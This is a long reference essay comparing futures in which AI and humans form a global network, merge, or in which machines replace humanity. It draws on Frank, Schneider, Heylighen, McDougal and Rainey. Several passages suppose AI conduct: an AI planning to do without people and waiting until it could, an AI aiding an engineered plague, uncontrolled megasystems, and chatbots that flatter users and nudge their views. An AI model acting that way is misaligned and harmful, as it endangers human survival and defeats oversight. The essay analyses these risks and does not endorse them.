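# Machine-only and human-AI hybrid futures: whether AI could replace humanity as the Earth's intelligence

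## What a planetary intelligence is and which futures are being compared

Planetary intelligence is information processing and decision-making that operates across the whole Earth and changes how the planet develops. Several writers on the long-run future expect it to arise, or think it partly exists already, but they disagree about what it will consist of. Some expect people and machines to form a single thinking system. Others expect machines to do all the thinking after humans have died out. The idea is well over a century old and draws as much on geology and astrobiology (the study of life in the universe) as on computing.

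The space scientists Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022) give the fullest definition of planetary intelligence in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*. They define it as collective knowledge that operates at planetary scale and has become part of how the planet's coupled systems work, meaning air, water, ice, rock and life acting on one another. Their nearest real example is the coordinated global response to CFCs, industrial gases that were eroding the ozone layer. They call this only "nascent" because individual people and governments made the decisions, each in its own place. In a full planetary intelligence, the feedback loop itself would be global, and knowledge of what is happening to the planet would change what happens next.

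They list five properties that such a planet should have. First, its intelligence must be emergent, meaning that it belongs to the whole, could not be predicted from the parts, and changes how the parts behave. Second, information must flow through networks that join life, technology and the physical planet. Third, that information must carry meaning. A biosphere responds to a change in oxygen levels as a signal, while nothing on a lifeless world does. Fourth, the whole must be a complex adaptive system, in which many partly independent agents interact to produce patterns that then affect the agents, and whose boundaries respond to signals from outside. Fifth, it must be autopoietic, or self-making, which means that it keeps producing the processes it runs on.

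Present-day Earth fails on the last of these. Frank and colleagues call it an "immature technosphere" (the technosphere is all the technology on a planet acting together), and they rank it below a planet that has only a mature biosphere, because industrial civilisation is degrading the climate it depends on. They express the problem as a ratio, taken from a climate model that Frank had helped to build:

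γ = (S × P × N) / (B × ΔT)

Here S is the climate's sensitivity to a doubling of carbon dioxide, P the carbon dioxide each person produces, N the largest population the planet can carry, B the birth rate without technology, and ΔT the temperature change the civilisation can tolerate. When γ is above 1, the civilisation pushes the climate into a new state within a few generations and its population crashes. In one run for an Earth-like planet, the trouble starts around the year 2800 and the population halves within three centuries. The model is far too simple to forecast dates, but it shows how a planet could have many intelligent inhabitants and still not be run intelligently.

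This definition doesn't require humans. Frank and colleagues make no firm claim about what sort of minds could build a planetary intelligence, except that they should probably be social, so a planet of machines could qualify, but a single machine that ran everything might not. They say a benevolent dictator would arguably fail the definition because the control would be local. The same reasoning seems to apply if the dictator were a computer in one building. The definition is a conceptual proposal. Nobody has measured its five properties for a whole planet, and Frank and colleagues call some of their own examples highly speculative. The looser sense given at the start is enough for comparing futures. It leaves out the requirement of self-maintenance, which is better treated as a separate question.

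### The noosphere and the global brain

A related term is "noosphere", from the Greek for mind. It was used by the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky and the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who discussed the idea in the 1920s and developed different versions of it.

Vernadsky's version of the noosphere is material. *The Biosphere and the Noosphere* (Vernadsky, 1945) estimates that living matter makes up only about a quarter of one percent of the biosphere's weight, yet living matter has produced a large part of the biosphere's rock. Vernadsky thought humanity was likewise a tiny mass with a huge effect, which he attributed to its brain. The online edition *biosphere and noosphere* calls the noosphere a "new state of the biosphere", in which humanity as a whole has become a geological force and faces the task of rebuilding the biosphere in its own interest.

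Teilhard de Chardin, in *The Formation of the Noosphere*, describes something more like a new layer of the planet, "an envelope of thinking substance" outside and above the biosphere. Machines have a large part in it. He argues that each machine now depends on all the others, and that together they are growing into one network around the Earth. He calls the result a "Brain of brains", but notes that it differs from a single brain because its units are people who think, while nerve cells do not. Unlike Vernadsky, Teilhard also expected the process to end in a union with a religious meaning.

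The global brain is the idea that people, computers and the networks between them form, or will form, one thinking system. The philosopher Susan Schneider is among those who have since defined it more closely. A global brain and a planetary intelligence could each exist without the other. A global brain that had no control over the climate or the oceans would not be a planetary intelligence. If machines alone ran the planet, they would be a planetary intelligence but not a global brain, which includes people. Both versions of the noosphere consist of human thought, so a world without humans could not have one in the sense its inventors meant.

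### The idea before 1950

The idea of a thinking planet began with the study of crabs. In 1838 the American geologist James Dwight Dana joined a voyage round the world to survey the crustaceans of the Pacific. Moynihan's *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?* describes how Dana noticed that several lines of crustacean had separately developed the shape of a crab, with a big head and the abdomen tucked underneath. In 1852 Dana named this "cephalization" and took it for a law of all evolution, by which animals tend towards larger heads and better brains. In 1864 he announced that the Earth had entered an Era of Mind. Darwin thought the theory madness, but other geologists took it up, and the name "Psychozoic" caught on for the new age. By 1877 the German philosopher Ernst Kapp was comparing the cross-section of a telegraph cable with that of a nerve.

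Vernadsky adopted the idea of cephalization largely unchanged, and thought anyone could verify it from a modern palaeontology textbook. He reasoned that the brain had been growing for geological ages, so the noosphere was inevitable and the accidents of human history could not stop it. He still held this view in 1943, in the middle of a world war, although in the 1920s he had wondered whether atomic energy would lead to self-destruction. He is a little less sure in his published essay than in the letters Moynihan quotes. In the essay, the "immense future" he promises depends on people not using their brains and their work to destroy themselves.

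The argument for inevitability is bad. As Moynihan remarks, Dana found the pattern he wanted to find. Even a real trend towards brains would not guarantee the survival of the species that currently has the most impressive brain. Bostrom (2009) points out in *The Future of Humanity* that an estimated 99.9% of all species that ever existed are already extinct.

Meanwhile, novelists had started to ask what it would be like to live inside such a thing. In a French novel of 1912, Gaston de Pawlowski imagined trade and cooperation slowly forming an organism that uses people as its cells, without anyone noticing. People built the machines to serve human ends, but gradually come to exist to feed the machines. The organism, which has no conscious experience, takes control of the world from humanity.

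Lionel Britton's play *Brain*, which opened in London in April 1930, presents much the same story as good news. Humanity builds a mechanical brain in the Sahara. It outgrows the desert and eventually does all the world's thinking, while people work in unison like its neurons. At the end it collides with a star, regretting that humanity had not collectivised sooner. Britton, a socialist who had gone to work in a factory at 13, longed for this future. The play revolted most critics. Bertrand Russell, who admired Britton, observed that a brain governs its body as an autocrat, and asked whether there is any reason to think that hair and nails like being cut.

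Hope and fear continued side by side. In 1920 the zoologist William Patten welcomed the giant organism he saw emerging from world trade, while the ant specialist William Morton Wheeler, who had popularized the word "superorganism", was disturbed by how much a worker ant has given up to belong to one. In Nazi Berlin the novelist Paul Gurk described a merged humanity that levels the mountains, replaces flesh with metal and wants machines to breed machines. In 1946 the American philosopher Oliver Reiser hoped for a democratic world-brain with radio and radar as its nerves, but reviewers saw a plan for dictatorship.

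Dana and his followers were hopeful decades earlier, but they were celebrating human dominance. Once the idea became a system that absorbs people, hopeful and fearful versions appeared within a few years of each other and described nearly the same events. That is some reason not to treat either mood as evidence about what will happen. Pawlowski's detail about the unconscious organism is also useful, because running a planet is different from having experiences, and none of the outcomes below depends on machines being conscious.

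### Six outcomes

The old visions describe quite different futures under one name. We can tell most of them apart by who does the thinking and whether biological humans are still alive.

| Outcome | Who does the thinking | Are biological humans alive? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control, with machines as tools | People, with machines as their instruments | Yes |
| Networked hybrid | People and machines, as parts of one system | Yes |
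| Merged hybrid | People physically joined to machines, or people who continue as software | Some, or none |
| Machine rule | Machines, in every decision that matters | Yes |
| Machine-only outcome | Machines | No |
| Collapse | Nobody, at an advanced level | Some, or none |

Gurk's novel comes closest to the machine-only row. Britton's play is harder to classify. If the Brain does all the thinking, the play shows machine rule, but if the people who serve as neurons contribute to the thinking, it shows a networked hybrid. Real cases could be just as hard to classify, since people might still take part in decisions whose outcome no longer depends on them.

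Bostrom instead sorts long-run futures by what becomes of humanity and its technology. His four families of scenario are extinction, recurrent collapse (civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers), plateau (technology levels off at or somewhat above today's level) and posthumanity. A condition counts as posthuman if it has at least one of several features, including a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, rare psychological suffering, or any other change of comparable size.

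He thinks that plateaus and recurrent collapses become less plausible the further ahead one looks. Suppose that each cycle of collapse and recovery has some chance of being the last, because it ends in either extinction or a breakthrough to posthumanity. Unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough, the pattern is certain to end eventually. With a 5% chance per cycle (an invented figure), the probability that the pattern lasts beyond 100 cycles is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. The cumulative probability of extinction, by contrast, can only rise, because extinction is permanent.

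Most of the six outcomes fit this scheme. Human control and the networked hybrid could each be a plateau or a posthuman condition, depending on the technology. The merged hybrid is posthuman. Collapse includes both the cycles and human extinction that leaves no other intelligence.

Humans are extinct in the machine-only outcome, but it doesn't fit Bostrom's description of extinction well. He describes dying out as leaving no meaningful replacement or continuation, and here a replacement of some sort runs the planet. The outcome also need not be what he calls an existential disaster, which is the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. Intelligence that originated on Earth would still exist. Whether its potential had been lost depends on what the machines are like and on what one thinks is worth having,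 so people who agree on all the facts could still disagree.

### Three border cases

Suppose first that everyone has uploaded and no biological human remains. Uploading means scanning a brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons and running that network on a computer. If it works, the original memory and personality continue as software. The machine-only outcome also has no living biological humans, but this case belongs with the merged hybrid because the minds doing the thinking used to be people. Bostrom would call this posthumanity. It could also be a special kind of extinction, in which a species turns into something else instead of dying out. Whether such a change ends humanity or continues it is a separate dispute.

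A merged hybrid could turn into a machine-only world without anyone dying, and with no obvious day when it happened. An uploaded mind could copy itself in minutes or hours, and improvements to the software would probably follow quickly. After enough copying and editing, the resulting minds might have no more in common with a human being than any other program has.

In the next case, a few thousand people live in a reserve and machines run everything else, which is machine rule rather than extinction. Bostrom likewise does not count a pandemic that kills 95% of humanity as extinction if some groups survive, because humanity could still recover. But that pandemic would leave 330 million survivors, based on the 6.6 billion people he counted in 2007, and they would have the planet to themselves. The people in the reserve have only what the machines allow them, and may have no more chance of recovery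 than if they were extinct. Bostrom's definition of existential disaster includes lost potential, so it covers them even though his definition of extinction does not.

If humans die out but the machines keep human genomes on file, the outcome counts as machine-only for as long as nobody is alive, because a genome is a record of an organism and not an organism. If the machines later grow people from these records, the world moves into machine rule, and the extinction turns out to have been temporary. Reviving humanity would also require living cells, a substitute for a womb, and someone to raise the children. Teilhard de Chardin argued that what people inherit from one another now passes mainly through language, schools and libraries, and that a newborn cut off from these is as helpless as one born a hundred thousand years ago. A store of genomes without human culture would therefore preserve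 the species only in a limited sense.

### Four tests of a serious scenario

It is easy to imagine futures, and much harder to say which of them deserve anyone's time. Bostrom separates pictures of the future that people offer as symbols or entertainment from those they put forward as literally plausible, and only the plausible ones matter here. The yardstick below is this reference's own, and it applies in the same form to the hybrid futures and to the machine-only one. A scenario is serious if:

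1. it is physically possible;
2. a route leads to it, and every step of that route has a known mechanism;
3. it would last once reached;
4. informed forecasters give it enough probability to affect decisions.

The physical test is easy, and most of the six outcomes will pass it. Scenarios tend to have more trouble with the test of the route. A mechanism counts as known if someone can explain, without gaps, how the step would happen, even if nobody has carried it out yet. Bostrom distinguishes difficulties that break down into many feasible steps, which only cause delay, from those that could block a technology permanently. The second kind arises when the technology requires a system so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build it by trial and error or test its parts separately.

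To last, a planetary intelligence must maintain itself. Today's industrial civilisation would not meet the standard Frank and colleagues set for this, so it would be odd to exempt machines from it. How probable a scenario must be to count as serious depends on the stakes. A 1% chance of a crash is enough to ground an aircraft, even though nobody would change their plans for a 1% chance of rain. When the possible outcomes include the death of everyone, an estimate of a few percent from people who know the subject is enough to make a scenario serious, though it may still be unlikely.

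The machine-only outcome also requires both that humans go extinct and that machines persist. Its probability is the probability of human extinction multiplied by the probability that machines keep going, given that extinction. If these were 10% and 50%, numbers chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic, the answer would be 5%. An argument that AI could kill everyone therefore addresses only the first condition. If the power stations failed a month later and the computers shut down, the outcome would be collapse. The two conditions are not independent, because the chance that machines persist depends partly on how humans die out. An AI that planned to do without people would have reason to wait until it could, but somebody could release an engineered plague with an AI's help at any time. AI also doesn't have to cause the extinction. A natural pandemic that killed everyone after machines could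 maintain themselves would also produce a machine-only future.

A networked hybrid future requires people to survive and to keep doing some of the thinking.

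## The case for a global network of people and machines

Susan Schneider thinks that many people with a phone are already becoming parts of such a system. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, sets out what she calls the Global Brain Argument. It has four premises:

1. AI keeps getting smarter until at least one "hyperintelligent" system exists.
2. At least one such system is a global brain, with a well-integrated presence across the world's internet.
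3. People become two-way nodes in that system by connecting to it.
4. If the first three premises hold, the connected people are part of a global brain.

The conclusion is that connected people become part of a global brain. Schneider believes the first and third premises are already true. She can't tell whether the second is true yet, because a global brain could have capacities that outsiders don't see, but she expects it to be true within five to ten years if current trends continue. She finished the paper in January 2025, so that would be roughly 2030 to 2035.

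The first premise is easier to satisfy than it seems, because "hyperintelligent" covers what Schneider calls savant systems as well as superintelligent AI, which would outdo humans at everything and doesn't yet exist. A savant system is a general intelligence that far exceeds people at some things and is badly deficient at others. General here means that it can combine material from different subjects and senses and respond flexibly to new situations, as dogs and octopuses also can. A chess program isn't general in this sense, because it only plays chess. Chatbots count as savant systems because they are general and can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but also make up facts, flatter their users and repeat the biases of their training data. Schneider's examples come from the GPT-4 generation, and better models make the premise easier to accept.

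Schneider infers from this that AI may never go through a stage of matching a normal human across the board, though many people expect it to do so before surpassing us. A savant system would have to get worse at its best skills to reach human level exactly, and no company has a reason to make it worse. People waiting for a human-like machine could therefore fail to notice when a stranger kind of AI arrives.

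### A system of global reach

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Schneider's working definition of a global brain is a hyperintelligent artificial system with five features. It is a complex adaptive system. It draws on a large amount of the internet's content. It has many of the capacities of a human brain, such as attention, memory, prediction and face recognition. Its nodes can be data centres, cameras, sensors or human users. It either acts on its own goals or is controlled by an organisation.

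An economy and a flock of birds are both complex adaptive systems, since nobody directs either of them. Schneider's argument requires only what philosophers call weak emergence, in which the behaviour of the whole would surprise someone who knew the rules for the parts but could be worked out from those rules with enough effort. Under strong emergence, which is more mysterious, this would be impossible even in principle.

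The fifth feature allows the global brain to be controlled by an organisation, which Schneider calls being "leashed in", or to be autonomous, setting its own goals and pursuing them whatever its owners intended. A single system could also be a mixture, with an owner who usually controls it and some parts that act independently.

Schneider describes how a global brain could develop through ordinary commerce. Google already connects its search, mail, maps, documents and translation, and by Schneider's figure it handles about 92% of search engine activity. Someone whose office edits everything in Google Docs can't really opt out. Each new connection also tends to make a product more attractive, as when a phone can open a car, find it and control its music. Connecting such different services takes software that can handle many kinds of information, so companies have a reason to link them with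 general-purpose AI. Schneider calls the result a proprietary AI megasystem. Governments also have reasons to link cameras, microphones and other sensors, whether to watch dissidents or to detect epidemics.

All of this relies on known mechanisms and explains well enough how a company could come to own a leashed-in global brain, but not how that system would become autonomous, which is the most important step. Schneider says that new goals could emerge from interactions between services, or from subsystems whose aims differ from their owners'. This may be true, but it doesn't explain how the system as a whole would become autonomous.

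Her forecast is also hard to check. She suspects that some governments run "shadow megasystems", which combine data from public services with the state's own sensors and supercomputers. At least one government probably wants such a system. But if no global brain has been seen by 2035, someone could still argue that a secret one might exist.

### One brain, several brains, or a market

Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon integrate their own services and often make it awkward to use a competitor's. Such competition should produce several global brains, which Schneider's argument allows for. These networks would overlap. One app can feed several of them, each using the same data differently, so even specialists may be unable to say where a network begins and ends. Schneider calls this the network identification problem. A user wouldn't know how many global brains they belonged to.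 She also thinks that interactions between rival services could combine them into a "hybrid megasystem" that no company planned.

Parts of a single brain can conflict, as when a person's reason opposes their gut feelings. But reason and gut share one body and die together, while a company can profit from a competitor's bankruptcy. Until rival networks depend on one another's survival in a similar way, it makes more sense to count them as several brains.

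A harder objection is that a global brain may be only a market with better software. Schneider herself compares hyperintelligence to a macroeconomic system. A market full of firms using AI could have the first four of her five features. It would lack the last, because no organisation controls a whole market, and a market such as the one for wheat doesn't set goals. A leashed-in global brain does have an owner, but that makes it a large company's computer network, and calling it a brain adds little. An autonomous global brain would be something new, but the route to it is less clear.

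Issues in Science and Technology's *World Wide Weird* uses the term "cognitive ecosystem" for a world in which technological networks reproduce the components of cognition. One of its examples is the 2016 American election, in which Russia appears to have used social media and bots to influence some voters. Activists of all kinds have since adopted the technique. Different groups use the same network against one another, much as animals compete in a forest, so an ecosystem describes the present internet better than a brain does.

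### People as nodes

For Schneider, a node is anything that supplies the system with information or computes something for it. A u-node (unidirectional node) sends data but receives none, like a fixed camera filming a beach. A d-node (dynamical node) is in a feedback loop, in which the system's response to its information changes the node, and it then sends different information. Someone scrolling through TikTok is a d-node because the platform records what holds their attention and uses it to choose the next video, which affects what they feel like watching after that. Brain implants would tighten the loop, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

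People often confuse the idea that a phone is part of its user's mind with the idea that the user is part of the network's mind. Philosophers have argued at length about the first. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a mind can extend beyond the skull, and gave the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook as his memory. Critics reply that notebooks and laptops aren't integrated closely enough with the brain's own processing, and that a healthy person who leaves the laptop at home can still think. Schneider leans towards the critics' view of laptops.

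Schneider's argument still holds, because a person can be part of a system even if the system isn't part of the person. A bank clerk takes part in the bank's decisions, although the bank isn't in the clerk's head. Likewise, a phone user is part of a system that processes information. Schneider doesn't claim that a global brain would be conscious or have feelings. Whether to call the system a mind is largely a choice of words, unless it has goals.

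What people contribute matters more. In Schneider's main example, social media, they contribute very little thought. She argues that platforms keep people watching by supplying a rapid stream of emotional material, which engages the brain's networks for reward and emotional learning. These compete with the networks used for deliberation. The platform collects reactions, and it may collect more of them when people reflect less. Being in a feedback loop with the platform does not by itself mean that people help to make decisions, since a room is also in a feedback loop with its thermostat but does not help to decide the temperature.

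The fourth premise therefore needs more defence than Schneider gives it. Under that premise, anything in a two-way loop counts as part of the brain. But a networked hybrid also requires people to do some of the thinking. If they only react to what machines show them, the outcome is closer to machine rule, even though everyone is connected.

### The megasystem control problem and dissolvence

Schneider doesn't recommend the future she describes. She and Kyle Kilian have raised the megasystem control problem, which is the problem of controlling many AI systems from different makers that interact on the same internet, whereas the usual worry is about controlling a single system that outthinks its makers.

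Suppose one company's chatbot summarises whatever people are discussing, a second company's program trades shares on the summaries, and a third company's platform promotes posts about sudden price changes. Each product does what its maker intended, but together they can turn a rumour into a crash, which produces more posts and then more summaries. This example is invented, but it follows Schneider's description. She says that studying one model to predict a megasystem is like studying one bird to explain flocking. Each company can test and correct its own product, but no company or government has authority over the combined system.

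Her evidence for this is thin. She cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AIs playing a simulated game of hide-and-seek began to stockpile objects to gain an advantage over each other, which OpenAI called emergent tool use. The experiment shows that competition can produce strategies that surprise the designers, at least in a small closed world. The general point doesn't depend on the experiment, though. Two medicines can each be safe alone but dangerous together, and testing them separately won't reveal the danger.

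Schneider went further when Markowitz interviewed her, and called losing control of a megasystem "far more plausible" than a single AI going rogue. She gave no estimate of either probability, but she made a better case that a megasystem would be harder to monitor, because there would be no single culprit to watch. Losing control need not be a disaster, since nobody controls the world economy and people manage to live with it most of the time. It becomes a disaster if the system can do something irreversible. Schneider mentions an accidental nuclear catastrophe and an AI-driven pandemic among the possible endings, so her argument gives no assurance that the people in the network will survive.

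The parts of a global brain would lose some freedom even if it worked well. Schneider uses the term "dissolvence", from a paper by Bernard Testa and Lemont Kier, for the loss of possible states that comes with emergence. For example, two independent switches have four possible joint settings, but if someone wires them to always match, only two remain. Similarly, a cell in an animal's body can do fewer things than it could as a separate organism, and people who form a society give up some of the freedom they would have in anarchy. In exchange, the whole processes information more efficiently.

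Schneider expects the loss to people in a global brain to be gradual, and compares it to slowly boiling a frog. They would rely on chatbots for intellectual work, advice and company, and might use their own creative and analytical abilities less. Companies would learn from each conversation how to persuade each user. In the interview she adds that chatbots nudge millions of people towards the same ideas while each person feels original.

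Dissolvence makes the parts more dependent on the whole without making the whole need them any more than before. An animal needs its liver cells for the work they do, and would need them just as much if they could live alone. If people think less because the network thinks for them, they come to depend on it more, while it has less reason to need them.

### The optimists

Writers in an older tradition described much the same network and looked forward to it. In *Metaman*, Stock (1993) holds that human society and its technology have already literally become a living creature, and that people are to Metaman what cells are to an animal. Although people make up this creature, their place in it may not be secure, because animals constantly replace their cells and Metaman already includes machines. If machines could do the work people do in it, Metaman might survive the change even though humanity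 did not.

Stock has since written a book about AI, *Generation AI*. According to Mindplex's *Generation AI and the common future of biology and technology*, the book still has human and machine thinking merging into a planetary superorganism. Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an article on the same book, gives a more direct reason why people would stay, which is that a future AI would have no need to get rid of humanity because we are so useful. Evidence could at least support or refute this claim, though it gives people a humbler role than being part of the superorganism.

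Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Free University of Brussels, has done the most to turn the metaphor into a theory. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen (2012) criticizes an argument from his own side. Some enthusiasts had claimed that a global mind would appear once the number of connected people approached the number of neurons in a brain, which they put at 10 billion. Heylighen points out that the accepted figure is now 100 billion, and that the comparison was only a loose analogy anyway. He also draws on biologists' finding that separate organisms have rarely become parts of a larger one, because free riders can enjoy the benefits of cooperation without contributing. He concludes that humanity is not yet a superorganism.

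Heylighen then looks for ways around the obstacle. People tend to conform to the majority, which puts pressure on free riders, and groups with cooperative rules tend to outcompete groups without them. Even selfish rulers can help. A warlord who wants to keep his territory does better if he protects it from internal conflict and exploitation, so over time he may turn into something like a government. Heylighen takes the warlord idea from the evolutionary theorist John Stewart.

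The internet makes cooperation easier still, because people can share knowledge without losing it. Someone who posts a program or an article may gain a reputation and useful corrections, and the contribution prompts others to add to it. Heylighen calls this stigmergy, coordination through traces that people leave in a shared medium, and Wikipedia is his best example. With his student Johan Bollen, he also designed algorithms to make the web learn. When many users follow the same sequence of links, the algorithms strengthen it, much as connections between neurons strengthen with use, and eventually replace it with a single link.

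People in this picture both supply the knowledge and benefit from it. In *Return to Eden?*, Heylighen (2013) argues that superhuman intelligence will be spread across all people and their artifacts rather than held in one AI system, and that nobody would be in charge. To those who fear totalitarianism, he replies that a more organic society would increase freedom and diversity. Dissolvence suggests the opposite, but both could be partly right. A person in a city can choose among far more jobs than a subsistence farmer, but would starve much sooner if food deliveries stopped.

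These mechanisms, the best in this tradition, explain why people would join the network but not why it would keep needing them. A trace on a web page can prompt a program, as well as a person, to add something. Bollen and Heylighen's algorithm would work equally well if software followed the links. In 2012 no program could write a decent encyclopedia article, so there was little reason to ask whether people or programs would leave the traces.

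Cadell Last, of the Global Brain Institute at the same university, places the network in a longer history of metasystem transitions, in which existing systems combine to form a higher-level system, as single cells did when they formed multicellular life. In *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*, Last (2015) describes these transitions and says he thinks the human system has gone through three. In *Global Brain*, Last (2020) suggests that people and information technology may together form a distributed superintelligence, and expects it to bring more cooperation and abundance. The precedent is encouraging for people because multicellular life still consists of cells, but it is limited because nothing else was available to replace the cells, and machines might be able to replace people.

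Last relies on politics as well as evolution to give people a place. *Global Commons in the Global Brain* (Last, 2016) proposes networks with automated and collaborative parts, which people would share and run together as a commons, outside the logic of both state and market. Somebody would have to carry out this political programme. If companies go on owning the networks, as Schneider expects, the reason for this human role disappears. *Big Historical Foundations for Deep Future Speculations* (Last, 2015) considers a future that fits the hybrid less well, offering a theory of "atechnogenesis", the possible birth of technological life. A form of life that could reproduce without biology might not need to include humans.

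Heylighen also co-wrote *The Human Takeover* (Lenartowicz, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2018), which gives a darker account of the present. It argues that the social, economic and political system already steers people's will and automates their thinking, because their survival depends on keeping up their social roles. In its view, AI might help people escape that dependence and govern the human world for the first time.

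### McDougal's planetary brain

Topher McDougal, who studies economic development and peacebuilding at the University of San Diego, is hopeful too, but he gives humans a smaller role. *Could a planet really develop a brain?*, an excerpt from his book *Gaia Wakes* (2025), sets out the "Gaiacephalos hypothesis". The Gaia hypothesis treats the Earth's environmental systems as a single organism. McDougal suggests that this organism may grow a brain and become conscious, and he insists that he means this literally.

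He bases this on four earlier jumps in the complexity of life: simple cells, complex cells, animals with brains, and centralised states. He sees the same sequence in each. Successful units first prey on others. As prey becomes scarce, they form relationships that benefit both sides. These relationships grow into large, unwieldy hierarchical collectives, and those that develop some central way of processing information do best. Industrial society is now preying on the planet. If it follows the sequence, corporations and the governments that regulate them will become more and more dependent on AI and may start to work together as the planet's brain. Such a brain would use a great deal of energy, and McDougal allows that the Earth might not be able to support it.

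In McDougal's scenario, humans would probably keep "supporting roles", subordinate to a higher intelligence with purposes of its own. His reason seems to be that new levels of life build on the old ones and that mutual benefit replaces predation. But scarcity favours partnership only with those who have something to offer. He lists the physical materials of this brain as chips, circuits, storage devices, cables and eventually quantum computers, but not people. He asks whether we would be part of it or would "have worked ourselves out of a job". He doesn't claim that his scenario is probable. If it happened as he describes, it would look more like machine rule than a networked hybrid.

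### What the network would have to need

The global network needs people now, because they build and repair its machines. To rule out a machine-only future, its defenders must also show that it will need people for as long as it lasts.

The network also has to need living people. In Nonzero's *Artificial Intelligence and the Noosphere*, Robert Wright suggests that ChatGPT is already a kind of collective mind, because it combines what many people have written. He says that its answer to a question about a historical event is roughly the one you would get if everyone whose writing on the event went into its training could vote. This gives people a much larger part in the thinking than scrolling does. But some of those writers died long ago, so a network could contain a great deal of human thought without including any living people.

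Schneider's definition leaves the same possibility open. Her examples of nodes include human users, data centres, cameras and sensors. If the people disappeared, the remaining machines could still satisfy all five of her conditions.

If several networks compete, one network's need for people isn't enough to protect them. A rival that learned to do without people could stop spending resources on human users and grow faster, and the others might have to copy it or shrink. Being nodes would no longer protect people in a network that didn't need them, though they could still survive if they controlled it or if it chose to look after them.

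## The case for humans and machines merging into one kind of being

A global network of people and machines might one day stop needing its people and discard them. A merger could prevent this, because a being can't easily discard half of itself. Writers who predict a merger mean one of two things. Some evolutionary biologists ask whether humans and AI could become a single unit of evolution, so that natural selection acts on the pair. In Silicon Valley, merging usually means that individual people will become part machine, through brain implants or by continuing as software. Either kind of merger could happen without the other. A family could hand down an AI for centuries without anyone having surgery, and a woman with a brain implant would still have children born without one.

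### What a new individual requires

A transition in individuality is an evolutionary change in which formerly separate units become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and some solitary insects gave rise to colonies. According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (2026), a transition is finished when the old units can reproduce only as part of the whole. A skin cell, for example, can't leave the body and found a line of free-living skin cells.

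Paul Rainey, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, has applied this theory to AI in several papers. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, starts from the conditions for natural selection. The units must vary, reproduce, and have offspring that resemble them, and their differences must affect how many offspring they leave. Whole honeybee colonies meet these conditions. They differ from one another, a successful colony founds new ones, and a new colony resembles the old one because it descends from the same queen.

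Human societies don't meet these conditions. One society may conquer or outgrow another, but it doesn't leave offspring societies that resemble it. Rainey thinks the chance of humans evolving something like a beehive is negligible. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) also holds that human societies may have gone through major transitions, but not transitions in individuality. That weakens Last's comparison between human history and the origin of multicellular life.

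A person with a phone doesn't count as a new individual either, at least for now. People vary and reproduce, but a person paired with a phone doesn't produce more such pairs. To become a new individual, the human and machine would have to reproduce as a unit. People would then have a protection that Schneider's global brain doesn't offer, because machines that could multiply only through human families couldn't outlast those families.

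Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that growing interdependence could produce such a composite. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets out how it might happen. "Autogenic" means the new component comes from within the lineage, as AI comes from humans, instead of joining from outside. The paper describes the conditions under which we could recognise such a transition. It doesn't predict that humans and AI will go through one, as the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) points out.

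### Rainey's three routes

On the route closest to the present, AI persists without reproducing. Companies retrain and update a system, and it keeps the improvements. Rainey compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. Such a system can still change human evolution by influencing how people communicate and make decisions, but the human-AI composite has no offspring, so it isn't a new individual. In a borderline case, institutions might allow people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI, though even then only the humans would be reproducing.

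Alternatively, AI systems could copy themselves with variations and evolve as separate lineages. Humans could then form partnerships with them, as unrelated species do in nature. But partners that reproduce separately can have different interests. Rainey expects that, like many biological partners, humans and AI would need some way to police each other, punish cheating or choose a different partner. If the partnership became close enough, the two could end up reproducing together. But an AI that can multiply without people doesn't need to stay with them, so this route starts without the protection that made a merger attractive.

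Rainey considers the remaining route the clearest candidate. AI becomes part of how a child develops, and parents reliably pass it on without anyone having to put anything into human genes. In his example, society ensures that every child receives an AI derived from the ones the parents used. Suppose a couple's assistants have spent years learning from them and advising them on health, work and money. The couple's daughter receives a device with an AI that has a copy of everything the assistants learned. This AI helps raise her, learns from her, and is the source of the AI her own children get. Another family's AI gives worse advice, and that family leaves fewer descendants. Human-AI pairs now vary and reproduce, and their offspring resemble them, so natural selection acts on the pair. Over many generations, people could come to depend on their AI completely, because nobody in the line ever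 has to live without one.

Rainey adds that parents already give their children old phones with the apps and subscriptions still on them. People also hand down hammers, but an AI, unlike a hammer, can learn from its owner, respond to them and change what they do next.

Rainey describes an experiment on bacteria to show that an outside rule could start the process. Researchers mixed two strains that differed only in colour, one glowing red and the other green, in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 of the communities and used each of the other 30 to start two new ones, with about 100 cells each. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an equal mix, which looks yellow, both colours lasted. The selection rule made the two strains evolve as a unit even though they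 had no means of reproducing as a pair. Rainey calls this kind of outside arrangement a scaffold. He expects partners to evolve ties that hold after the scaffold is gone, but he bases this on mathematical models, not on this experiment.

A scaffold based on families would have to be very strict. Rainey says that people and their gut bacteria would evolve as a unit if babies got the bacteria only from their mothers and never picked up others. The same should apply to AI, but people would constantly break the rule. A twenty-year-old whose assistant dates from her birth will want a friend's better one, and she can copy it in a minute. Most people also use models from the same few companies, which leaves little variation between families for selection to act on.

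Human generations are also slow. At 28 years each, ten generations take 280 years, while companies replace their AI models several times within one childhood. A government could forbid people to switch, and Rainey worries that states or religious groups would use the handover to steer behaviour. Without such a ban, inheritance within families looks too unreliable and too slow to tie humans and AI together before AI becomes something quite different.

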